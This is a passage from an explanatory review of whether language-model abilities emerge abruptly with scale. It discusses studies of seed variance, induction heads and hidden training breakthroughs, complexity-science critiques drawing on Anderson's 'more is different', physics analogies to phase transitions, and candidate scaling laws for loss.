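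Wu and Lo then sorted the questions by how well models below the threshold had answered them. As compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. Below the threshold these trends roughly cancelled out, so the average score stayed flat. The average began to climb when scores on the easy questions started to improve again.

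One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the one that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that recognises the topic but misses the negation does worse than one that guesses at random. This fits Wei's 2023 observation that scores on some tasks fall before they rise, a pattern the simple formula for exact match can't explain.

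On this account, the average can turn sharply upwards without a sudden change on any group of questions. The evidence is biased, however, because Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the small models' results. This guarantees that the groups will differ below the threshold, so only the shapes of the curves are informative. Wu and Lo also examined only the models' outputs, so the study doesn't show whether a mechanism inside the models changed.

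Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the rise. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions and averaged the two. On MMLU, the average predicted the rise, while a standard S-curve fitted to the same models did not. But they had located the threshold by eye in the full results and chosen the type of curve to suit the pattern they had already seen. A forecast made before anyone trained the larger models would be more convincing.

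### Hundreds of copies of the same model

Researchers usually train one copy of each size of model, which is enough if the random seed hardly matters. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the seed can matter a great deal for particular skills.

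Zhao and colleagues' main task was adding long numbers, with the answer's digits in reverse order and hints marking the digits' positions. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. The researchers varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and trained 200 copies at each size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one with scores near zero.

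Summaries of such results can mislead. In this invented example, a copy that learns the skill scores 90% and one that doesn't scores 0%.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that learn the skill | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Average score of all copies | 27% | 41% | 54% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but no medium model scores near 41%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90%, even though the share of successful copies rises by the same 15 points at each step. Someone who trained one copy of each size would have a 42% chance of seeing a single clean jump and would never see a gradual rise.

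The real results were similar. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of copies with at least 20% accuracy and the average score of those copies mostly increased gradually. At the low end, however, successful copies appeared suddenly when the models went from two layers to three, and Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change when they widened the smallest models. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Researchers who test only a single series of models can easily set the threshold too high, because most copies just above the minimum size still fail.

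In a second task, which involved counting, one series of models improved suddenly and another almost linearly, though the two differed only in their random seeds. Over part of the range, wider models did worse on average because fewer of them succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving with width. A dip in a published curve could therefore come from luck with seeds or from a falling success rate, as well as from the opposing trends that Wu and Lo describe.

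The two clusters might still have been a product of exact match, since one wrong digit ruins a 40-digit answer. To check, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test problems:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i \ell_i(x)$$

Here X is the set of problems and ℓ<sub>i</sub>(x) is the loss on token i of the answer to problem x. The average loss would hide a rare mistake. If a model gives 39 tokens a probability of 99.9% each and one token a probability of 1%, the average loss is only 0.12, but the highest is 4.6.

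The maximum is also a fair test of the metric explanation because it can't magnify small differences. If two copies differ by some amount on this measure, their losses must differ by at least that amount on some token. The clusters remained, most clearly at sizes where success and failure were about equally common. They also remained when Zhao and colleagues used the lowest probability of any token, so the logarithm in the loss doesn't explain them. In the counting task, the failures were more spread out.

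These experiments are evidence of a real gap between copies that have a skill and copies that don't. They are mostly evidence against a jump in the probability of success, except at the minimum size. They don't identify the mechanism the successful copies use.

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, 80 copies of the smaller model formed two clusters, and the split also appeared in the loss. But one cluster scored near 0% and the other at chance level or a little above it. The experiment mostly separated copies that could give an answer in the right format from copies that couldn't, so it provides little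 evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

A grammar experiment provides better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. They then tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which only the second rule works. Models with three layers scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most copies scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

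In the same experiment, the probability of success rose steeply with a change in the training data rather than with scale. The training set also included statements for the model to copy, some with a clause embedded in the middle. Such sentences favour the correct rule. When their share reached 10%, average accuracy rose from near zero to about 80%.

It isn't clear how common such splits are in large models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of copies trained with different seeds. Late in training, the copies of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. This suggests that seeds matter less at scale, but two models can agree on most text and still differ in a particular skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which abilities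 generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differed substantially.

### Changes inside a network during training

Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the network, and most of it concerns a single model during training. The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Attention heads are components that look up information from earlier tokens. After "A B C A B", an induction head finds the earlier "A B" and raises the probability of C.

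*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through training. The heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period. The researchers measured this improvement with a continuous score that compares the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The overall loss had only a small bump. The researchers also changed the architecture to make the mechanism easier to form. Models with one layer then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models made the change sooner. These results support both a jump in the score and a change in mechanism during training, and the architecture experiment connects the two.

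However, a sudden improvement can come from a gradual internal change. Researchers who analysed networks that had grokked modular addition found that the mechanism for solving new problems grew gradually during the long plateau after memorisation. The score rose sharply once that mechanism replaced the memorised answers. Even with induction heads, a controlled study found that many heads developed gradually and only their combined effect changed sharply.

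*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) bears on all three claims. It studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. The probability of the correct token rose sharply when models learned particular attention patterns, both during training and from one size to the next. Altering a small set of attention heads could bring out an ability before it would have appeared naturally. Larger models learned the patterns sooner on average. Some of the failed copies in a study like that of Zhao and colleagues may therefore simply have been slower to learn, although this wouldn't explain copies that had settled on the wrong grammatical rule.

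Other changes during training still appear under a continuous score but aren't clear jumps. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. For most types of grammar, the gap widened over the same period in which accuracy improved, while the training loss fell smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring therefore didn't create the improvement, but the improvement wasn't necessarily abrupt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch between modes of behaviour during training, even when researchers measure probabilities, so an ability that comes and goes this way has no single threshold. Results on ten common datasets remain stable during the same training.

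Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes that a smooth loss might hide. They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each digit of 1,250 answers. Each training update moves the parameters in a space with millions of dimensions. Their method splits this movement along chosen directions and credits each direction with part of the change in loss. To a first approximation,

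$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \big(b \cdot \nabla L(x)\big)\big(b \cdot \Delta\theta\big)$$

where x is an example, b is a direction and Δθ is the change in the parameters. The gradient ∇L(x) gives the effect on the loss of a small movement in each direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped together digits whose credited loss changed in similar ways.

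Grouping by the ordinary loss separated the digits by position but didn't pick out carrying. The best group was 51% carries, but roughly half of all additions have a carry into a given column. With the loss split by direction, the best group was 97% carries. The researchers also found groups that matched grammatical constructions in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The average loss of these groups was smooth, but parts of it changed suddenly. This is the reverse of the metric explanation, because the smooth measure hides an abrupt change.

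Kangaslahti and colleagues' headline figure is weaker evidence of abruptness than it seems. They report that 36% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough", compared with none when they used the ordinary loss. They define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if it comes, on average, after the overall loss has levelled off. Every curve has such a moment, however gentle, so the figure counts late changes that may not be sudden. Some of the plotted curves do turn sharply, which is better evidence. A direction is also not a mechanism, and they acknowledge that one direction may combine several concepts. Their study supports abrupt changes in parts of the loss during the training of two small models, but provides little evidence about jumps in scores between models of different sizes.

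Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claimed a transition in an even smaller model. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around 230 to 250 passes through the text, the statistics of the words it produced shifted while the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous and internal, but they calculated them from generated text and counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text. A word such as "you" therefore needs three correct letters in a row, and exact match over several tokens is the mirage paper's standard example of a metric that produces a sudden rise. They cite Anderson's essay as a reason to expect abrupt reorganisations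 in large networks, but their evidence comes from a tiny network and doesn't rule out the possibility that the metric produced the shift.

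## The objection from complexity science, 2025 to 2026

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) comes from three researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They argue that researchers on language models have lost the main idea behind "more is different", which they take to be a claim about how scientists can describe a large system. On their view, a jump reported since 2022 might not be an example of what Anderson described, even if it were real and still appeared on every continuous score.

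### What "different" refers to

They take "different" to mean new variables and rules that apply to a system as a whole and let scientists ignore most of its details. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with a few aggregate ones, and an effective theory predicts the system from the aggregate variables alone.

Their main example is a fluid. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and a complete description gives the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics treats the same water as a continuous substance with bulk properties such as mass and pressure, and predicts how it will flow. The molecules still obey their own laws. But for someone who knows the bulk properties, learning where each molecule is adds nothing useful to the prediction. The technical term is that the bulk properties "screen off" the molecules. If M stands for the bulk properties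 and m for the state of the molecules, the condition is

$$P(M_{\text{later}} \mid M_{\text{now}},\, m_{\text{now}}) = P(M_{\text{later}} \mid M_{\text{now}})$$

Real systems meet this condition only approximately. Engineers can safely ignore quantum mechanics when they build a bridge, but economists who predict recessions from unemployment and interest rates, without tracking every individual, get less reliable results.

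A new description of this kind can arrive gradually, and Krakauer and colleagues state that emergence doesn't require abrupt change. Scores can also jump without revealing a new description. GPT-3's largest model adds far better than the next largest, but researchers can't tell from the scores what they could track inside it instead of 175 billion parameters, or what rule would predict its behaviour. Accuracy is also an aggregate number, but it predicts little except accuracy on similar questions.

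The vocabulary is more theirs than Anderson's, but the reading fits his best examples. The phase of a superconductor, for instance, is a single quantity that stands in for an enormous number of electrons, and Josephson's law predicts a current from it. Chandra and colleagues quote Anderson's statement near the end of the essay that each level "can require a whole new conceptual structure".

The reading fits less well with Anderson's looser remark that simple extrapolation fails for large aggregates, which doesn't mention new variables. It also plays down his denial of constructionism. Fluid dynamics would still be a useful effective theory if physicists could derive all of it from the molecules, but Anderson cared a great deal about whether anyone could have found the higher-level theory by starting from the lower level.

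### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues write that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold.

| Condition | What has to happen | Evidence they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding generic parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A change in the structure of an image network's weights |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly as a control variable varies, and a new description then fits it | Jumps in test scores, which they consider insufficient |
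| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and makes use of them | An internal model of the board in a network trained on the game Othello |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that can encode the regularities in its data | Relatively little for language models |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help to solve different ones | Language models that extrapolate numerical series without further training, though other reported abilities proved fragile |

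Krakauer and colleagues don't accept every odd curve as evidence of emergence. In some neural networks, the loss on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern known as double descent. Others had proposed this as a case of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues reject it because ordinary linear regression can produce the same pattern.

Krakauer and colleagues were more persuaded by work that Guth and Ménard were still preparing, which found that the network's weights reorganise at the peak of the double descent. The variation among the weights changes from an exponential pattern to a power law. This change in structure coincides with a change in performance, and they call the result an emergent capability.

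The Othello network comes closer still to having the kind of variable they want. Researchers trained it only on lists of legal moves and found that its internal activity encoded the state of the board, which they had never shown it. A board position is a good coarse-grained variable because thousands of different games can lead to the same position, and someone who knows the position and whose turn it is can work out the legal moves without knowing the earlier ones.

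Krakauer and colleagues add the caveat that a later study described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb instead of one compact representation. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board to predict moves. This seems a little harsh, since Kenneth Li and colleagues, who made the original discovery, reported that altering the encoded board changed the network's predictions. In any case, the finding doesn't depend on scale, since it concerns what one network learned and could be seen without comparing models of increasing size.

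Krakauer and colleagues' list of conditions is looser than their argument. They call coarse-graining, together with a compressed description that still predicts, the minimum for any claim of emergence, yet their conclusion reserves the word for cases that meet "one or more" of the five conditions. Generalisation, as they define it, can occur without anyone having identified an aggregate variable, so a defender could point to models that solve unfamiliar kinds of problems and claim to have met the standard. The stricter minimum requirement comes from their reading of Anderson.

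### Order from simple parts and order from text

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish between two sources of order. In physics and chemistry, simple parts that follow simple rules can produce complex structures, a process they call "knowledge-out" emergence. For example, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond into quartz, the crystal becomes piezoelectric. It produces a voltage when squeezed, even though nobody trained or selected the atoms to do this.

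Brains, economies and language models take much of their structure from a rich environment, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-in" emergence. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually to fit a vast amount of human writing. An ability such as addition may therefore come more from the text than from the interaction of many similar parts.

Krakauer and colleagues don't rule out emergence in such systems. Birds in a flock keep their distance from one another, match direction and stay together, so the whole flock steers around obstacles. Evolution shaped the birds, but a few variables still describe the flock. To show that this is emergence, though, a biologist has to know both what the birds do and what the flock does. A test score measures only the behaviour of the whole. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that scores alone can't establish emergence in a language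 model, and that researchers have to look inside it.

They illustrate the point with a program that works only when it is complete, for instance because it needs a final control loop. Suppose a programmer writes a 200-line program for sorting names, adding one line a day. If it produces no output until it is finished, it will score 0% for 199 days and 100% on the last. Partial credit won't smooth the curve, because the unfinished program has no output to grade. The jump is real, but it happens only because the programmer added the last missing line. A jump that survives a change of metric could have an equally ordinary cause.

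The example works against jumps, but it also exposes a difficulty in the objection. The finished program has a simple higher-level description, that it sorts names, and this predicts its output without reference to the code. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that all engineered systems screen off irrelevant details in this way, but say that because such systems arise by design, people rarely call them emergent. The program is therefore disqualified by its origin, not by a lack of coarse-grained variables. Anderson's case for new laws doesn't depend on origins in this way, and his hierarchy included living things and societies, which also adapt to their surroundings.

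The distinction is more useful as a warning about evidence. With enough parameters and text, a model could in principle match the regularities in its data one by one, without forming a simpler representation of them. Krakauer and colleagues call this possibility "more is more". They admit they have no theory of which tasks larger models can learn this way and which require a new internal organisation.

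Other critics set a stricter standard than Krakauer and colleagues, who leave it open to evidence whether language models show emergence. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) defines emergence as global order that grows from local interactions, and requires a single local rule that the system applies repeatedly until it settles. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, each with its own parameters, so it would fail this test regardless of its capabilities.

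### Size, temperature and the number of spins

Wei and colleagues used "phase transition" as a synonym for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that a language model's abilities come in distinct phases like water and ice. They note that a physicist usually varies a single quantity, such as temperature, whereas "scale" in the language-model plots can mean the amount of human text, the number of network parameters, or both.

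That contrast needs some refinement, because temperature also summarises a vast number of molecular motions. It works as a control parameter because little else matters. Two samples of pure water at the same temperature and pressure will normally be in the same state. Training compute works much less well. GPT-3 was better than LaMDA at arithmetic, although they were trained with almost equal compute. Scale leaves out too much, including the choice of training data.

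The curves also behave differently. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) describes a magnet in the Ising model, below its critical temperature, as a physicist turns an external magnetic field from negative to positive. With more spins, neighbours hold one another in place for longer, so most of the change in magnetisation happens within a narrower range of the field. The susceptibility, the rate at which magnetisation changes with the field, grows without limit near zero field as the number of spins rises. Compressibility behaves similarly when a liquid boils.

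For a block of N cold spins like the one described earlier, taking the average value from −0.8 to +0.8 requires the field h to change by

$$\Delta h = \frac{2\,\text{artanh}(0.8)}{N} \approx \frac{2.2}{N}$$

A block of 1,000 spins needs only a hundredth of the change in field that a block of 10 needs. The number of spins and the field are separate quantities, and adding spins makes the response to the field sharper. Temperature can replace the field, as when iron becomes magnetic on cooling.

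In the 2022 plots, by contrast, scale is the horizontal axis, so no other quantity could grow and sharpen the threshold. A closer parallel would need a separate control parameter and one curve for each model size.

Du and colleagues came close to this when they plotted scores against loss for models of three sizes. If loss corresponded to the magnetic field and parameters to spins, the largest model's curve should have been by far the steepest. Instead, models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss, which is the opposite of how a magnet behaves. This isn't conclusive, because they compared only three sizes, smaller models can't reach the lowest losses, and parameters may not be the right parts to count.

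A threshold at a finite size is not a decisive objection by itself, since every real magnet is finite too. Butterfield endorses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's proposal that, roughly, a finite system undergoes a phase transition if its infinite idealisation does. This allows us to say that a kettle of water really boils. It isn't clear what the infinite idealisation of a language model would be. Extending the horizontal axis for ever adds models far beyond the threshold but doesn't change the curve around it.

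Butterfield defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class. This definition supports Wei and colleagues more than his account of phase transitions does. If the comparison class consists of smaller models, an ability they lack is novel by definition. Robustness is more doubtful, because thresholds moved so much when developers changed the training data or methods.

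Groups of language models resemble a magnet more closely than a single model does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues had copies of a model play a naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a word and earn a reward if they match. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that for every model and word pair tested, the outcome became more predictable as the group grew, until it was practically certain. Reaching that point took as few as two agents in some cases and around ten thousand in others.

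For one word pair, groups of six or more reversed the agents' individual preference, according to City St George's, University of London. The researchers also developed a theory for infinitely large groups, which explains why outcomes that are random in small groups become nearly certain in larger ones. NERDS presents the result under the phrase "more is different". The comparison with Anderson is fairly close, because "more" refers to the number of interacting parts and the theory predicts what happens as that number grows.

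### Broader meanings of emergence

Berti and colleagues view the link with Anderson more favourably. They write in their survey that his definition of emergence holds true for today's large models, and they suggest treating orders of magnitude in parameters and training compute as levels of complexity. These don't fit Anderson's hierarchy, in which things at one level consist of things from the level below and need new concepts to describe them. Cells consist of molecules, for example, but biologists need concepts for cells that chemists don't need for molecules. A model with 100 billion parameters doesn't consist of ten models with 10 billion, and researchers describe both in the same terms.

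Anderson's sequence from ammonia to crystals is a better precedent, but Berti and colleagues don't name a concept that becomes indispensable when a model grows tenfold, as orientation does in Anderson's sequence.

Krakauer and colleagues had cited an earlier version of Berti and colleagues' survey as an example of how the argument about effective theories gets lost. Berti and colleagues have since adopted much of their critics' position. In the revised survey, they state that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They propose asking whether a simple internal circuit tracks an ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit screens off the weights. Researchers are beginning to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, they write, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested.

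The revision is not entirely consistent, because Berti and colleagues still describe emergent abilities as appearing abruptly and compare them to phase transitions. But on the central point, they now accept the demand for new variables and don't claim that anyone has met it for most abilities.

Hong and Hong base their expectation of abrupt reorganisations on Anderson's view that each level, in their words, "demands its own effective theories". But a new theory can be necessary without any abrupt change, as with fluids.

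In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) surveyed the subject from physics to sociology and wrote that the idea of a phase transition in language models is more than a metaphor. He credited Wei and colleagues with making it "concrete and rigorous", but then gave good reasons for doubt.

Physicists usually identify a new state of matter by an order parameter, a quantity such as magnetisation that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. McKenzie noted that finding the right one can take insight worthy of a Nobel Prize, and that language model researchers are still struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities. He also repeated Kadanoff's point that true discontinuities exist only in infinite systems. The 2022 definition and graphs made the claim concrete enough to test, but by McKenzie's account they don't make it rigorous by the standards of physics.

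McKenzie's general definition gives the defenders more support. He defines emergence by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He writes that nobody has established whether discontinuity, unpredictability or the other features often associated with emergence are necessary or sufficient for it. A single parameter can't add, so a model's ability to add is emergent in this sense, but so are a pocket calculator's ability to add and any ability of a small model. The definition therefore doesn't explain what is special about a score threshold.

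McKenzie also suggests comparing the whole with a random configuration instead of with its parts, because models score near chance until they reach the threshold. This comparison restores the threshold, but it measures performance rather than how a whole differs from its parts.

His survey also describes a neural network that has a proper phase diagram. In Hopfield's 1982 model, memories are patterns of firing across neurons. Physicists calculated how the network's ability to recall them depends on noise and the ratio of stored memories to neurons. The capacity is about 0.14 memories per neuron, so a network of 1,000 neurons can store about 140 memories and one of 10,000 about 1,400. Beyond that, the network produces spurious memories. The ratio is a control parameter separate from the network's size, and a theory gives the position of the threshold, whereas Wei and colleagues had no comparable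 parameter or theory for arithmetic.

Havlík argues for emergence in a more demanding sense, in which an ability belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of individual neurons. He draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of "weak emergence", in which the only way to find out what a system will do is to simulate it. Havlík takes this to mean that a neural network's abilities have to develop through training before anyone can know what they are. As evidence of how sensitive networks are, he cites a study in which changing one initial weight by about 10<sup>−10</sup> had as much effect as replacing all the initial weights with new random values.

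This argument doesn't depend on score thresholds. Havlík acknowledges that transitions in physics depend on parameters such as temperature, and that the number of interacting parts is only a precondition. He also argues that if people had only ever built large models, the abilities would still exist, but nobody could define them by their absence from smaller models. He therefore defends the word "emergent" but abandons Wei and colleagues' definition of it.

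Havlík doesn't name any new variables either, and his criterion is in tension with the one that Krakauer and colleagues use. If running a system is the only way to learn what it will do, it can't have an effective theory, because such a theory would let us predict its behavior without running it. Havlík concentrates on Anderson's claim about the difficulty of derivation, while Krakauer and colleagues concentrate on his claim about the need for laws.

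The sensitivity to initial weights may even help the critics' programme. Copies of a network that start from different random weights usually reach similar losses, although their final weights differ. When they do, much of the detail in the weights doesn't matter for the loss, and there may be coarser variables that do.

### Specialised parts inside a network

In *More is different in AI* (*Physica A*, 2026), Ido Kanter, a physicist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, applied Anderson's theory of broken symmetry to the inside of a network. The paper compares systems by how much their parts reveal about the whole. In an ordinary magnet, watching one spin over time reveals the equilibrium state of the whole system, so watching more spins adds no information. In a spin glass, even watching many spins does not reveal the equilibrium state.

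Kanter describes both cases as "more is the same". In a trained network, even a single node, one of the network's small units, carries some information about the overall task, and more nodes carry more. He calls this "more is different". Bar-Ilan University's *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026) presents the result as a reversal of roles between AI and physics.

Rosner, Gross and colleagues, including Kanter, reported related experiments in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026). They trained a six-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The final layer has 12 attention heads with 64 nodes each. The researchers silenced all but a few heads or nodes and counted the tokens that the model could still predict correctly at least once.

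| Heads left active | Tokens recognised | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,867 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 18,061 | 20.9% |
| 12 | 23,188 | 36.5% |

Two heads together recognise considerably more than twice as many tokens as one head does on average, and they are more accurate, which is good evidence that they cooperate.

With one node active, the model recognised about 3.7 tokens. When the correct answer was one of them, the model gave it 40% of the time, compared with 27% for guessing among them. However, it answered almost every question with one of these tokens, and only about 3% of those answers were correct.

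The link with broken symmetry is serious. The training procedure doesn't assign particular words to particular heads. If all the heads in a layer started identical and training involved no randomness, they would remain identical and the network would learn almost nothing. Different random starting values allow them to specialise. Swapping two trained heads, along with their connections, also gives an equivalent network, much as reversing every dipole in Anderson's crystal leaves its energy unchanged. Wei and colleagues did not offer a parallel of this kind.

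However, "more" in these experiments means more nodes left active in one trained network. Rosner and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes, so their results can't show that an ability appears at a certain scale.

Kanter's contrast also measures something different from what Krakauer and colleagues look for. The spins in an ordinary magnet largely repeat one another, so a single number, the magnetisation, can describe them all. Specialised nodes repeat one another less, so a description that omits most of them loses more. In a summary of the paper, Bar-Ilan University's physics department attributes the difference to learning, which changes the interactions in a network, while those in physical systems are fixed. Specialisation may therefore make a trained network harder to describe with a few variables, unless researchers can group its nodes by the functions they perform together.

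## Candidates for laws of model behaviour, 2020 to 2026

If a jump in a test score isn't a law in Anderson's sense, some other regularity in language models might be. Three candidates are the model size at which a score rises above chance, the loss at which it does so, and the power law relating loss to scale.

Anderson's examples suggest four tests for candidate laws. A level-specific law should be about variables that describe the whole system, still hold when lower-level details change, predict cases that nobody has measured yet, and be compatible with the rules that the parts obey. The law for Josephson's current passes all four. It is about phase, it holds for superconductors made of different metals, Josephson predicted it before anyone had seen the current, and it is compatible with the laws that electrons obey.

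A language model's outputs follow from its parameters by arithmetic. Any true statement about its scores is compatible with that arithmetic, so compatibility doesn't help to distinguish between the candidate laws.

### A threshold in model size

The number of parameters describes a whole model, so a size threshold at least uses the right kind of variable. But the threshold shifts with training data and answer format. More training data lowered the MMLU threshold from tens of billions of parameters to less than one billion. Doubling an answer's length can quadruple the model size required, according to the formula in the mirage paper.

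A size threshold found in one model family also poorly predicts the threshold in another. GPT-3's arithmetic score first rose from near zero at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA's did so only at about five times that size.

A moving score threshold could still be part of a law if a formula predicted how it moves. The mirage paper gives such a formula only for the effect of answer length, and the lawlike part of it is the smooth relation between loss and model size on which it is based.

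### A threshold in loss

A loss threshold is more stable if model size doesn't help predict test scores once the loss is known. Du and colleagues found that this roughly held for the models in which they placed the threshold near 2.2. The result isn't trivial, because loss is an average over all kinds of documents, while a test score depends on a few tokens of each answer. They noted one exception in the published LLaMA results, where the model with 65 billion parameters scored worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suspected that LLaMA's developers had smoothed the curves.

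The figure of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Researchers can remove most of this dependence by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens. If tokens average four bytes, a loss of 2.2 nats per token is 0.79 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokens average five bytes would have a loss of 2.75 nats per token.

*LLMs on the Line* compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and changed one factor at a time. It confirms that, in these units, a different tokenizer barely affects the relation between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to test questions, whereas even removing duplicate documents from the training data shifts it slightly.

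The same experiments suggest caution about thresholds in general. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, no model in one series scored above chance, but the series' loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve.

Loss is not a single variable until someone specifies the text it is measured on, and the choice of text causes more trouble than the tokenizer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the RedPajama models seemed better at a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

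*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same validation loss can perform differently on a task. It attributes this to the loss being an average that counts every token equally, although some tokens matter much more than others for a particular skill.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can learn next. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, a 1-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.71 did better after further training on specific tasks than one with a loss of 2.61.

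A loss threshold is therefore a local regularity. Researchers who train a model of a new size on the data mixture that Du and colleagues used can expect the model to stay at chance on MMLU until its loss falls to about 2.2. For a different mixture, they have to measure the threshold again. The threshold also does not explain why scores on some tests start to rise at 2.2 while scores on others improve from the start.

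### The power law of loss

The power law of loss holds under more changes of detail than either threshold does. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 wide layers and one with 48 narrow layers, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, had losses within 3% of each other. When they tested models on books or Wikipedia instead of the kind of web text used in training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in the same way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reproduced several of the main results with models that had only two layers and read 100 tokens at a time.

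The law describes only the best model of each size, however, and a badly tuned model can fall far from it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied models with as few as 4 million parameters, a range in which other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. They saw no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per scale, but it was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. This restriction to well-tuned models doesn't disqualify it as a law, since the ideal gas law also applies only to a gas in equilibrium.

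Tuning mattered less as models grew. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A description that leaves out the settings therefore becomes more accurate as the system grows. This resembles Anderson's sequence from ammonia to crystals more than a jump in test scores does. But the change was gradual, and the researchers tried to find a formula for it without consistent success.

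In the same experiments, Lourie, Cho and colleagues also tested the power law's predictions by fitting it to models with up to 34 million parameters and checking it against models with up to 268 million. They warn that small errors compound over longer extrapolations.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out where their own formulas had to fail. At around 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>12</sup> tokens, give or take a factor of ten, the compute formula gives a lower loss than the data formula allows. The conflict came largely from their advice to increase data slowly as compute grows, which the Chinchilla results later overturned.

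The form of the law is more stable than its numbers. Exponents vary with the data and the fitting method. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, can produce an exponent less than half its proper value. But variable constants are normal in physics, where Ohm's law holds even though every wire has its own resistance.

Of the three candidates, the power law has the best claim to be a law. It is smooth, with each doubling of model size lowering the loss by the same percentage, so it does not identify a size at which models become different.

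### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that a smooth loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out one way this could happen. They assumed that a model learns separate skills, which they called quanta, and that each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all. A well-trained model learns the most frequently used skills first. The k-th skill is used with frequency

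$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose that each example needs exactly one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

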